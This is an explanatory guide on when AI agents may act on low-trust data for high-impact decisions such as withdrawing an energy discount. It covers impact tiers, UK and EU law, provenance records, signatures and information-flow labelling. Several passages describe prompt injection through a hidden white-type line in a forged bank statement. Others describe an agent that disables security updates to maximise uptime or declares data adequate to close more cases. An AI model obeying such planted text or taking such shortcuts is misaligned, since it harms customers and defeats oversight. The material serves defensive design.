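# When an AI agent may use low-trust data for high-impact decisions: validation, provenance and human review

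## Which decisions need a check on their data, and what the check decides

An AI agent is a system that reads data, chooses steps and takes actions through software tools, with little step-by-step direction from people. A chatbot can draft a letter about an unpaid bill for someone to decide whether to send, but an agent can look up the account, conclude that the customer owes money, send the letter and block the account without waiting for anyone's approval. Organisations have begun to connect such agents to payment systems, customer records and benefit files, so a wrong date of birth or a forged invoice can lead to a refused benefit or a lost payment before anyone has looked at it. Clerks also act on bad data, but an agent does so faster and with fewer people in a position to notice.

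A decision is consequential if it materially affects a person's money, rights, health, work or liberty, or if it is hard to undo. A consequential decision that goes against the person concerned, such as a denial, suspension or removal, is an adverse action. Data is low-trust when nobody has established its origin, accuracy, integrity (whether someone has altered it) or fitness for the decision. Low-trust data may be true, but nobody knows whether it is, and the agent's output looks the same either way.

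A hypothetical energy supplier gives low-income households a discount on their bills. Its AI agent checks whether each household still qualifies and can withdraw the discount from those that do not. The agent uses the supplier's billing records, documents that customers upload (payslips, benefit letters, bank statements), and income estimates bought from a data broker, a company that collects and resells information about people.

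All three sources are low-trust data for this question, even the billing records. Those records are mostly right about payments, but they contain nothing about income, and a household that always pays on time may be poor but careful with money. An uploaded benefit letter may be out of date or forged, and the software can misread it. The broker provides only a number, so the supplier does not know whether the estimate came from a survey, a loan application or the average for the street.

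### The gate and its four outcomes

A gate is a check, enforced outside the agent, with four possible outcomes: proceed, human review, independent verification, or exclusion of the data. The agent proposes an action, such as withdrawing an account's discount, and submits the supporting data. The gate then checks whether that data meets the action's requirements.

The agent may proceed if the data is good enough. For example, it may act on a household's written report of a new salary if the household attaches the contract and confirms the change when the supplier calls back.

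Human review suits cases where the facts are available but someone has to judge what they mean. For example, a self-employed customer with two good months and ten bad ones may or may not count as low-income, depending on how the supplier's rules treat irregular earnings.

Independent verification is for facts that are missing or doubtful. The supplier confirms the fact with a source that does not rely on the data being checked, such as the office that pays the benefit. A second broker that bought its figures from the first would not provide independent confirmation.

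Exclusion removes a piece of data from the case. The check might exclude the broker's estimate because it describes the previous tenant, or because the contract with the broker forbids this use.

Organisations easily confuse human review with verification. A reviewer who sees only the broker's number can't check it any better than the agent could. If the case lacks a fact needed for the decision, sending it to a person only means that the person has to guess instead of the agent, and takes the blame if the guess is wrong.

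Exclusion also differs from the other outcomes because it removes an item of data but leaves the case undecided. The gate then has to run again on the remaining data. For example, once the broker's estimate is excluded, the household keeps its discount unless the billing records and an old payslip are enough to support withdrawing it.

A check also needs a default for what happens while a case waits. The supplier in the example leaves the discount running until the check is complete, which costs it some money on households that no longer qualify. Suspending the discount first would itself be an adverse action based on unchecked data, which the check is meant to prevent. For an outgoing payment, the safe default is instead to hold the money until someone has confirmed the invoice.

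### Why the agent cannot run its own gate

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that it is enough to instruct an agent to check its data and act only when it is satisfied, though that would be simpler. Six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued the guidance jointly in May.

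The most direct threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Text from outside sources enters the same working context as the agent's own instructions. For example, a customer might upload a forged bank statement with a line in white type saying that the bank has already verified it. The agent reads that line along with the figures. If the same agent also checks the statement, the hidden line can lead it to accept the forged figures.

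This can also happen without an attacker. The agencies point out that developers typically train large language models, the text-predicting systems at the core of these agents, to produce output that people rate highly, not to recognise when a question is beyond their knowledge. Such a model may fill a gap in its data with something plausible. If it makes up an income figure this way, it can, for the same reason, confidently answer yes when asked whether its income data is sufficient.

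An agent may also find shortcuts to its goal. The agencies give the example of an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they need reboots. If operators measure a discount agent on cases closed per day, it could take a similar shortcut by judging the data adequate.

The supplier gives the agent no standing permission to change a tariff. Instead, the agent submits a proposal, and separate software looks up how serious the action is, examines the data and returns an outcome. The software issues a credential only if the outcome is "proceed", and the credential is valid only for that change. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend each part of this arrangement: a central policy decision point for each request, just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, and constraints that agents cannot override. They warn in particular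 against checking permissions only once, at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision long after the conditions that justified it have changed.

The same agencies want agents to consider the trust level of their data sources, and to stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain. This need not contradict the agencies' other guidance if the agent may ask for more checking than the gate requires, but never less.

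Software with fixed rules cannot read a bank statement, so a gate that judges documents will probably need a model of its own. The agencies suggest a secondary agent that checks new tasks against policy before execution. This helps against some errors, but a second model that reads the same statement can be misled by the same white type. The gate's rules should therefore depend, as far as possible, on facts that a document's text cannot change: who sent it, when it arrived, and whether anyone has confirmed it.

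### Putting a decision in an impact tier

How much checking the data needs depends on the harm a mistake would do. Nobody needs to verify the broker's estimate before using it to choose which customers get a leaflet about loft insulation, but the same estimate is a poor basis for taking money away from someone. An impact tier is the class an organisation gives a decision, based on that potential harm and how much of it the organisation could undo.

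The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. For a check on data, it seems better to leave likelihood out of the tier. The likelihood of a mistake depends largely on the data, which the check will examine anyway, and including it would lower the tier whenever someone felt confident about a source. The organisation can instead account for likelihood when it sets its review threshold, the estimated probability of error above which a case goes to a person. "Impact" is too coarse, so it helps to split it into the severity for one person and the number of people affected, and to add the time before anyone notices the error.

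Severity is the harm that a plausible mistake would do to one person, and the person to consider is someone at high risk, not the average customer. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, takes a similar view in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The same decision can matter greatly to some people and hardly at all to others, and the ICO says that an organisation that cannot reliably tell them apart should apply the legal safeguards to everyone. An energy supplier usually cannot see which household has a newborn or a patient on a home dialysis machine, so it should choose the tier that suits those households and apply it to all.

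The number of people an error affects depends more on its cause than on any single decision. Each withdrawal concerns one account, but if the income column in the broker's file has shifted by one row, the file lists another customer's income for everyone in it.

A decision is reversible only if undoing it leaves the person where they would have been without it. Reversibility is easy to overestimate because restoring a database entry takes seconds. A refund in April repays money a household lost in January, but it does not undo a month spent in the cold.

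How long an error goes unnoticed depends on who can see it. A customer who loses a discount finds out from the next bill, but one who keeps a discount by mistake has no reason to complain, so that error can last for years. The ICO warns in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a discussion of agentic AI, that reduced oversight may let harms persist longer before anyone notices and corrects them.

Number and time multiply. If an agent takes *d* adverse actions a day, a share *e* of them is wrong, and *t* days pass before anyone notices, then the number of wrong actions by that point is

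*N* = *d* × *e* × *t*.

Suppose an agent makes 200 withdrawals a day, 3% of them are wrong, and the first warning is a monthly bill (these figures are invented). *N* is then 200 × 0.03 × 30 = 180 households. With quarterly bills, the same agent and data give an *N* of 540. Sending a confirmation letter on the day of the withdrawal would cut the detection time *t* to perhaps a week, and *N* to 42. This is a cheap improvement for a supplier that cannot yet do much to reduce the error rate *e*.

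Three tiers are enough for the example. In the low tier, a mistake does little harm and the supplier can undo it completely. In the medium tier, a mistake costs real money or spreads into other decisions, but the supplier can repair most of the damage. In the high tier, a mistake can harm a person in a way that a later correction does not undo. Severity sets the starting tier, and the other three measures can raise it but never lower it. Averaging the four would be wrong because a good refund procedure would then offset the harm of a winter without heating.

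### Why the tier belongs to the action

The supplier's agent does several very different things, so a single rating for the whole agent may not suit all of them, even though companies buy, approve and insure whole systems.

| Action | What a mistake does | How many people | Can the supplier undo it? | When someone notices | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind a customer that proof of income expires soon | Minor annoyance | Possibly many | Yes, with a second message | Within days | Low |
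| Change the income on a customer's file | Nothing at first, but later decisions use the figure | One household, many decisions | The entry, yes; decisions already taken, only in part | Possibly months | Medium |
| Renew the discount for a year | The supplier pays a discount that it does not owe | One household | It can stop future payments | Possibly never | Medium |
| Withdraw the discount | A poor household loses money it needs for heating | One, or thousands if a data file is wrong | The money, yes; the cold weeks, no | At the next bill | High |
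| Reclaim past discounts and pass the debt to a collector | A demand for money, and perhaps a damaged credit record | One household | With difficulty, because other companies now hold the record | When the collector writes | High |

Labelling the whole agent "high-risk" would send every reminder to reviewers, who would soon stop reading them, while labelling it a "customer-service tool" would let the debt collection go ahead without review. Labels on agents also go out of date when someone connects a new tool. In one Australian Signals Directorate scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting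 off an alert. Checking each payment at the time it was made might have stopped this.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) proposes an authorisation profile for each agent deployment, to link a company's delegation policy to the system's design and oversight. This profile is a sensible place to record the tiers, as long as each action has its own entry.

The change to a customer's file belongs in the middle of the table because a wrong income figure, once stored, can affect many later decisions. The ICO reports that people it consulted had the same concern about inaccurate information in an agent's memory. Whoever assigns the tiers has to check what each action will trigger without further human involvement. If a nightly job removes the discount from every account marked "proof expired", then setting that mark withdraws the discount and belongs in the high tier. A letter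 asking for new documents also belongs there if the discount lapses when nobody replies.

### Who decides that a person must approve

The six agencies say that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and that this decision is "not delegated to the agentic AI system". They also advise organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval, and to place approval checkpoints wherever errors would have serious consequences.

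The agencies' examples of such actions come from IT security: system resets, outbound network traffic and the deletion of critical records. None concerns a person's income or benefits. Each organisation has to work out which of its own actions count, through the risk assessment that the agencies recommend. In the supplier's case, withdrawing a discount from a poor household seems to matter at least as much as resetting a server.

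The guidance also says that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which, taken literally, would exclude the supplier's agent from any role in withdrawals. But the same document recommends agreement among several agents and approval by a person for high-stakes actions, and these controls would be pointless if agents were never involved in those actions. The most workable reading is probably that an agent may gather the evidence and prepare the case, while a person takes the step that would cause harm if it were wrong. Agreement among agents adds little when the data is the problem, because five agents that read the same wrong income in a broker file will agree on it.

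An organisation that adopts this rule in effect sets its review threshold for the high tier at zero, so a person reviews every case however good the data looks. This policy is defensible, but expensive for a supplier with a million accounts. The guidance is not binding, and the law allows more automation, subject to conditions.

### When the law requires safeguards

In the European Union, the main trigger for a check is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It protects people against decisions that software makes alone, including those that rest on profiling, if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. GDPR.eu's copy of Article 22 lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent.

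In the United Kingdom, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The new articles cover nearly the same decisions. A "significant decision" is one that has a legal effect for the person or "a similarly significant effect", and it counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. A token signature is not meaningful involvement. But a UK organisation may now generally automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and enables them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

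Tighter limits apply when a decision rests even partly on special categories of personal data, such as health data. A supplier can come under these limits unexpectedly, because a customer may well prove a low income by uploading a letter about a disability benefit. The UK provisions also bar solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a pre-approved public-interest ground for using personal data.

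Withdrawing an energy discount can be a significant decision. If the customer is legally entitled to the discount, losing it is a legal effect. If the discount is voluntary, the answer depends on how much the loss matters to the customer. The ICO tells organisations to consider the effect on a person's financial circumstances and on access to essential public and private services, and gives a bank account frozen on suspicion of fraud as an example of a decision that can qualify. A supplier would be unwise to argue that withdrawing a discount on a low-income household's heating bill does not qualify. However, the ICO text is a consultation draft. *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, by the law firm Freeths, gives 29 May 2026 as the closing date for responses.

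The draft exempts software that merely applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as a list of the payment cards that a shop accepts, because it makes no decision of its own. An agent that weighs a payslip against a broker's estimate is not exempt, because it evaluates personal information.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended use rather than assessing each decision. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems intended for use by or on behalf of public authorities to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them (artificialintelligenceact.eu). It also includes systems that evaluate creditworthiness, except those for detecting financial fraud. A private supplier's own discount would normally fall outside the benefits entry, but the agent could fall within it if the supplier ran the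 scheme on behalf of a public authority. An agent that also scored customers' ability to repay debts might also fall under the creditworthiness entry.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed them, and its recitals cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national governance and conformity-assessment frameworks. According to the Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which concerns products under EU safety legislation. Systems on the market or in service before the relevant date generally come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Article 22 of the GDPR applies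 regardless of these dates.

These provisions cover fewer decisions than a high-impact tier should. An agent that pays £400,000 against a forged invoice in a company's name may not have made a decision about an individual or used a system listed in Annex III. The money may be unrecoverable within hours, so the payment belongs in the high-impact tier even if no statute requires it.

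## Recording where the data came from

Once an organisation has put an action in a tier, it needs to know where the data behind the action came from. The provenance of a piece of data is the record of who made it, how and when, and what anyone has done to it since. The energy supplier's gate can check almost nothing about a bare figure such as "household income £22,800", because the figure could be from a payroll firm, a customer's guess or a postcode average, and these tend to be wrong in different ways.

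### The minimum record

Eight fields are enough for the supplier's case, and each one helps a checker find a particular error.

| Field | What to write down | Error that a checker can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Originator | The person or organisation that first stated the fact | A guess that looks like a measurement, or two sources that copied from one |
| Method of collection | Payroll run, survey, customer's statement, statistical model | A postcode average in place of one household's income |
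| Dates | When the fact was true, and when someone collected it | Last year's salary, or the previous tenant's |
| Later custodians | Everyone who has held the data since | A gap during which someone could have altered the data |
| Transformations | Every conversion, calculation and match, with the software that did it | A misread digit, or a record joined to the wrong account |
| Version | Which edition of the file or document this is | A decision that rests on a figure the originator has since corrected |
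| Intended purpose | What the originator collected the data for | A marketing estimate that serves as proof of income |
| Permission to use | The contract, consent or legal basis, with its limits | A use that the contract or the law forbids |

The date field needs two entries, one for when the data was delivered and one for when it was collected, because bought data is often older than it looks. A file that a broker delivered yesterday may contain incomes from loan applications made three years ago.

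The purpose for which data was collected matters because it determines how much the originator had reason to spend on accuracy. A company that sends out holiday brochures loses only the price of a stamp if it overestimates someone's income by £10,000, so it will not spend much on getting the estimate right. Health records raise the same problem. Gary Dickinson, a consultant on electronic health records, proposed a "purpose of capture" field in a submission to a US government health-IT site, so that users could check whether the original purpose is compatible with each purpose the data is later used for.

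Organisations are most likely to leave out the transformations, because many happen inside their own software and nobody thinks of them as part of the data's history. But a transformation can change a figure as much as anything that happened before the data arrived.

### One payslip in the PROV model

PROV is a general-purpose model for writing such a record. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published it as a recommendation on 30 April 2013. *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a figure. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. In PROV, an agent can be software, an organisation or a person, such as a payroll clerk.

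Suppose a customer works for a bakery and uploads a photograph of her March payslip, which a payroll firm issued on the bakery's behalf. The supplier's software reads her monthly pay as £1,900 and multiplies it by twelve to get £22,800. The income limit for the discount is £20,000 (all these figures are invented), so the AI agent proposes to withdraw it. In PROV's notation, the main part of the record looks like this:

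```
wasGeneratedBy(payslip, payroll_run, 2026-03-31T09:00:00)
wasAssociatedWith(payroll_run, payroll_firm, -)
actedOnBehalfOf(payroll_firm, bakery)
wasDerivedFrom(photo, payslip)
wasDerivedFrom(monthly_pay, photo)
used(multiply_by_12, monthly_pay, 2026-04-03T10:16:00)
wasGeneratedBy(annual_income, multiply_by_12, 2026-04-03T10:16:00)
```

According to the first three lines, a payroll firm acting for the bakery produced the payslip on 31 March. The next two trace the monthly figure to the photo and the photo to the payslip, and the last two show how the software turned monthly pay into annual income.

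A checker starts with the annual income and works backwards. When she reaches the photo, she sees that the £1,900 includes £400 of back pay. The customer's regular pay is £1,500 a month, or £18,000 a year, which is below the limit. A reviewer who had only the final £22,800 would have found nothing wrong with it.

W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) describes a similar search. A blogger suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She learns from the provenance record that a chart company grouped a government dataset by region before drawing the chart, and she finds the name of the employee who did both.

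The supplier can vouch for the upload and the multiplication because its own systems carried them out, but it knows about the payroll run only from the photo. It can record this difference using PROV bundles, which are named sets of provenance statements that have their own provenance. The supplier can put the statements about the payroll run in a bundle attributed to the customer, and the rest in one attributed to its own document system. A checker can then see which parts of the history depend on the customer's word.

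PROV can also record changes. If the payroll firm issues a corrected payslip, the new payslip is a separate entity, linked to the old one as a revision. An "invalidation" marks when an entity expires or ceases to exist, such as when a benefit letter reaches the end of its one-year validity.

But a record can follow PROV and still be nearly empty. Most fields are optional, and W3C gives an example that records when an entity was created without naming the activity that produced it. PROV has no dedicated attributes for purpose or permission, so an organisation has to add its own. The supplier therefore needs its own list of compulsory fields, and its gate should reject records that leave them blank.

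An AI agent can also use data without relying on it. If the agent opens the payslip, the billing history and the broker's estimate before it proposes a withdrawal, a log of those steps does not establish which item justifies the proposal. In a similar example from W3C, a painter mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas, so the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint.

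Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what AI agents do, separate evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that merely influenced it. A tool's output can sway a decision without justifying it, and a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The supplier can act on this distinction by requiring each proposal to name the item that shows the household's income to be over the limit. (Marking data as untrusted while the agent is still working on it is a separate task.)

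The same survey distinguishes how a provenance record is created from how well it is protected against later changes. An AI agent can make up a source as well as a figure, so the software that receives and converts the files should write the record. It should also make later edits detectable, for instance by storing with each entry a short code computed from the previous one. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of such tamper-evident traces in the systems they reviewed, but they selected the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so other systems may well have them.

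### What a signature proves

A digital signature could help with the weak part of the payslip's record, which rests on the customer's word. The payroll firm's software would compute a hash, *h* = *H*(*d*), which is a short fingerprint of the document *d*, and use a secret key to turn *h* into a signature *s*. The supplier would recompute the hash from the file it received and use the firm's public key to test whether *s* matches it. If anyone had changed even one digit of the pay after signing, the hash would be different and the test would fail. A certificate, issued by an organisation the supplier trusts, ties the public key to the firm's name.

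The best-known scheme for attaching signed provenance to files is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA designed it to let creators disclose who made or changed a file and what they changed. C2PA (2025) says it preferred established standards to new ones, and its certificates use one of these, X.509. Version 2.3 of the specification, *Content Credentials* (C2PA, 2026), is dated 5 January 2026. Most of the publicity concerns photographs and video, but Parsons and Rosenthol (2024), in *Content Credentials & the C2PA*, count documents as content too.

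An earlier edition of C2PA's *Content Credentials* has the checker validate a credential's signature and time-stamp, the statements attached to the file, the files used to make it, and the content itself. The checker also confirms that the issuer hasn't revoked the certificate. Without that step, signatures made with a key stolen from the firm would pass.

If all these checks succeed, the supplier knows that someone with the payroll firm's key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. The content may still be wrong. For example, a clerk at the firm may have typed the wrong hours before the document was signed, and the signature would still be valid. The signature also does not show whether the payslip belongs to this customer or to someone with the same name, or whether she has a second job.

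Who signed the data also matters. Suppose the customer photographs a forged payslip with a camera app that adds its own credential. The valid signature proves that the app produced the photo and that the photo is unaltered, but not that the payslip is genuine. A gate that checks only whether data is signed would accept the photo, so the originator field should name the signer and state what the signer could verify.

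### Why a missing signature means little

An unsigned document may still be genuine. C2PA describes adoption of its scheme as "opt-in", so the document may never have had a credential. A customer who prints a signed payslip and scans it also loses the signature, without meaning to deceive anyone.

Some invented numbers show how little the absence tells the supplier. Let 1% of uploaded payslips be forged, let none of the forgeries carry a payroll firm's signature, and let 2% of the genuine ones carry one. The probability that an unsigned payslip is forged is then

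0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 1.02%,

against 1% before anyone looked for a signature. If 95% of genuine payslips arrived with signatures, the same calculation would give

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%.

That would be a good reason to ask the payroll firm, though about five in six unsigned payslips would still be genuine. C2PA reports that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials. That figure counts organisations across all kinds of media, but the supplier needs to know what share of its own customers' documents arrive signed. For now that share is probably close to the 2% case, and a rule that penalised unsigned documents would mostly affect people whose employers use old payroll software.

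A signature that fails the check is more informative than a missing one, because something has changed since signing. A program may have compressed the file, so a failed check is a reason to verify the document with its issuer, not to accuse the customer.

### Provenance for bought data

A payslip concerns one person, but a broker's file may cover every household in a region, and the supplier needs the broker to describe it. The Data & Trust Alliance, an industry group, wrote its Data Provenance Standards for this kind of exchange and took version 1.0.0 to OASIS, a standards organisation, for further development. In *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Lisa Bobbit, a Cisco engineer who co-chairs the OASIS committee, lists the eight areas that the standards cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. These areas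 closely match the minimum record and add the level of protection the data needs and the uses the provider forbids.

OASIS's work on the standards has taken longer than planned. Its *Call for Participation*, which contains the committee's charter, gave late 2025 as the target for publishing final standards. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) announced a draft dated 7 May 2026, with public comments open until 12 June. A supplier that writes the standards into a contract should say which text it means, since the Alliance's "1.0.0" and the OASIS draft of "1.0" are easy to confuse.

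These standards help with some of the supplier's questions more than others. The charter provides for tags on databases, tables and columns. A tag on the income column could show that a statistical model produced the figures, which is enough to stop the supplier from treating them as measurements. But a column tag cannot show how the broker arrived at £31,000 for one household, or whether the broker matched the right person to the address. To find that out, the supplier needs the history of that single row, which it would have to ask for separately in the contract.

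The committee also excluded judgements about misinformation from its scope, calling them "beyond provenance", so the broker can fill in every tag honestly and still sell bad estimates.

Recording where data came from matters more when the supply chain is long. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions, which must identify and reduce risks to people's rights and be able to demonstrate how they did so. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) describes this as especially important for AI systems whose supply chains involve several parties that process personal data. The guidance does not bind a private energy supplier, but a customer who has lost a discount is likely to ask how the supplier handled these risks, and saying that a broker sent the data would not adequately answer that question.

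### How much provenance each tier needs

The following table combines the minimum record with the impact tiers. It is not a published standard, and an organisation would have to adjust it to its own actions.

| Field | Low tier: send a reminder | Medium tier: change a stored income, renew a discount | High tier: withdraw a discount, reclaim money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originator | Whoever supplied the data | Named, on the sender's word | Named, with evidence from outside the file |
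| Method of collection | Optional | Known for the source as a whole | Known for this item |
| Dates | Date received | Date received and date the fact was true | Date received and date the fact was true |
| Custodians and transformations | Optional | The organisation's own steps | Every step from the originator to the final figure, with the original kept |
| Version | Optional | Current version marked | Exact version stored with the decision |
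| Intended purpose | Known for the source | Compatible with keeping a customer file | Compatible with judging one person's income |
| Permission to use | Required | Required | Required |

The permission field is the same in every column because a forbidden use is unlawful even if the harm is small. In the high tier, an item with a gap in any other field cannot support an adverse action until someone fills the gap, which a reviewer can do only by contacting the originator.

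The billing records do well on nearly every row. The supplier created them, knows every system that has held them and can reproduce every calculation. They fail on the purpose row because the supplier collected them to charge for energy. They can support withdrawing a discount from an account that has closed, but even with good provenance they cannot show that a household has become richer.

Uploaded documents reach the medium tier easily because the supplier can log the upload and its own reading of the file. To reach the high tier, they need evidence about the originator from outside the file, such as a valid signature from the payroll firm or a confirmation from the employer. A customer has a motive to forge a payslip that keeps her discount, but hardly any to forge one that loses it. When the supplier proposes a withdrawal based on her own payslip, the likelier faults are therefore an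 old document or a wrong reading, as with the back pay. The supplier should focus on checking the date and the transformations, and can ask her whether £1,900 is her normal monthly pay.

The broker's estimate of household income comes with only a delivery date, which qualifies it for the low tier at most. More provenance might not raise its tier. If the broker discloses that the figure is an average for the street, the record is complete, but the estimate is still unfit for a decision about one household, because poor people also live in streets with a high average income.

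### Whether anyone can afford it

A supplier with a million accounts doesn't have to document all eight fields separately for every item it holds. The method, the intended purpose and the permission are usually the same for everything from one source, so the supplier can record them once for each source or contract and link each item to that entry. Software can fill in other fields automatically, because the upload system already has the time, the account and the version of the program that read the file. Dickinson makes this point about medical records, where the source system may already hold the purpose of capture, so the clinician has nothing extra to type.

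Some evidence suggests that standard records save work. OASIS cites an IBM report on tests of the Data Provenance Standards, in which the time to clear data for use fell by 58% for third-party data and 62% for IBM's own. IBM helped propose the committee. The percentages cover only clearance time, not the cost of producing the records or the quality of later decisions. They suggest little more than that a large buyer of datasets can recover part of its costs.

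Tracing a single item's history back beyond the supplier's own systems takes the most work, but the supplier has to do it only when it wants to act against someone. At the 200 withdrawals a day in the earlier example, it would trace 200 histories a day rather than a million. Bobbit similarly advises organisations to start with datasets that are both high-risk and high-value, and to involve vendors and data brokers later. The supplier should depart slightly from that order and question the broker early, because the broker's file is the riskiest data it has.

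If the supplier can record only a few fields for each case, it should start with the originator, the date on which the fact was true, and the transformations. These let a checker find out whether anyone knew this household's income, whether the figure is still current, and whether the supplier's software has distorted it. The full list of custodians matters less when the supplier can ask the originator for the figure again. When the originator is unknown and nobody will pay to find out, the supplier can leave the item out of the case and let the discount continue.

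## Keeping track of untrusted data inside an agent

A provenance record covers a payslip until the agent reads it. After that, the agent tends to lose track of where information came from, because a language model does not keep its inputs separate. The software around the model joins the supplier's instructions, the customer's request, the documents and the results of earlier steps into one text, and the model generates its output from all of it. If it then writes "household income: £22,800", nothing in the output shows whether the figure came from the payslip, came from the broker's file or has no source.

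This mixing also makes prompt injection possible. Developers train models to disregard instructions hidden in documents, and filter documents for suspicious wording, but these defences only make attacks less likely to succeed. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which attackers beat one combination of such defences every time and 12 others about as easily.

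Information-flow tracking, an idea from 1970s computer security, uses ordinary software around the model to keep track of untrusted data without changing the model.

### How a label follows a value

The software attaches a trust label to each input as it arrives. The label records how far anyone may rely on the data, and it stays with the data through processing. The simplest scheme has two labels, untrusted (0) and trusted (1).

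Every derived value then gets the lowest label among its inputs. If the software computes *z* from *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, then

*L*(*z*) = min{*L*(*x*₁), …, *L*(*x*ₙ)}.

(Security researchers usually reverse this order, putting untrusted at the top, and call the operation a "join", but the result is the same.) For a model's output, the inputs are everything in the model's context, because nobody can tell from outside which parts affected the output.

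Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the minimum labels that the organisation has set for that tool. Let *L*(*c*) be the label of the context in which the agent decided to make the call, and *L*(*a*ᵢ) the label of the call's *i*-th argument, such as an account number. The call goes ahead only if *L*(*c*) ≥ *r*₀ and *L*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ *r*ᵢ for every *i*, where the *r* values are the minimums. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out this procedure formally for AI agents at Microsoft.

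For the customer with the bakery payslip, the labels work out as follows.

| Value | Made from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Account number | The supplier's login system | Trusted |
| Income limit, £20,000 | The supplier's scheme rules | Trusted |
| Monthly pay, £1,900 | The uploaded photo | Untrusted |
| Annual income, £22,800 | Monthly pay × 12 | Untrusted |
| "Over the limit" | Annual income and income limit | Untrusted |
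| Proposal to withdraw the discount | Account number and "over the limit" | Untrusted |

A withdrawal is in the high tier and requires trusted data, so the software refuses the call and the gate sends the case for human review or independent verification. One uploaded photo has lowered the label of the whole decision, and ten years of good billing records would not raise it, because the rule uses the lowest label among the inputs rather than the average. The agent can still send a reminder that proof of income expires soon, because that doesn't require trusted data.

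The label must also remain attached to the data after the agent has finished. If the agent writes £22,800 into the customer's file without its label, next month's run will treat the figure as the supplier's own, trusted data. Costa and colleagues therefore pass the label on to any storage that a tool may write to.

A program can also lose an untrusted label when it skips a step. Suppose it starts with "over the limit: yes" as the supplier's default and changes this to "no" if the payslip shows a low income. If the payslip shows a high income, the program skips the change, and the "yes" keeps the default's trusted label even though the payslip determined the result. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a flaw of this kind that could leak secrets in CaMeL, one of the systems compared below. To prevent this, the tracker has to lower the label of every value that the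 skipped step could have changed.

### When everything becomes untrusted

When an agent keeps a single conversation, the first untrusted document lowers the label of the whole conversation from then on. The agent then can't make any call that requires trusted data, even one that has nothing to do with the document. This is over-labelling, which means the label is lower than the document's actual influence justifies.

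Costa and colleagues measured how much label checks reduce task completion using AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, which testers plant as instructions in data that the agent reads. With no attack under way, a basic agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 98.8% of the banking tasks. Adding label checks, with no other changes, reduced this to 37.5%. On Slack tasks, completion fell from 93.3% to 20.0%.

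Labelling each field separately recovers part of this loss. The supplier's own system recorded which account uploaded the payslip and when, so those two fields can be trusted while the pay, the employer's name and any free text stay untrusted. The requirements can also differ by field. For a letter to the customer, the supplier might require a trusted address but allow the wording to use data from the upload.

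Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark targeted it. This makes the comparison clean, but it also guarantees that every field attacked in the test was already marked as untrusted, which matters when interpreting their results. A supplier doesn't know in advance which field an attacker will pick, so it should treat every field as untrusted by default and exempt only those it can vouch for.

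Another remedy is to keep the untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. The software stores the text under a name such as "payslip_pay" and shows the model only the name. The model can pass the named value to a tool without reading it, so the conversation keeps its label. If the planning model has to read everything, the software can find out afterwards which inputs influenced its answer and run the step again with only those. Costa and colleagues mention this approach but do not use it. If the agent reaches the same proposal without the broker's file, the software can ignore the file's label.

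They also describe an exception for narrow answers. A separate model reads the untrusted text and may answer only yes or no, or pick from a short list. A single yes or no can hardly carry an instruction, so a policy may accept it for important actions despite its untrusted origin. The version they tested leaves this exception out. The supplier should also leave it out for withdrawals, because the answer to a yes-or-no question such as "Is this household's income over £20,000?" decides the whole case.

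### Raising a label after a check

If labels could only fall, the supplier could never act on a payslip, however thoroughly it checked the document. Tracking systems therefore allow endorsement, which raises a value's label after a check. Whether the check is sufficient is a matter for validation, but the tracking system determines exactly what gets the higher label.

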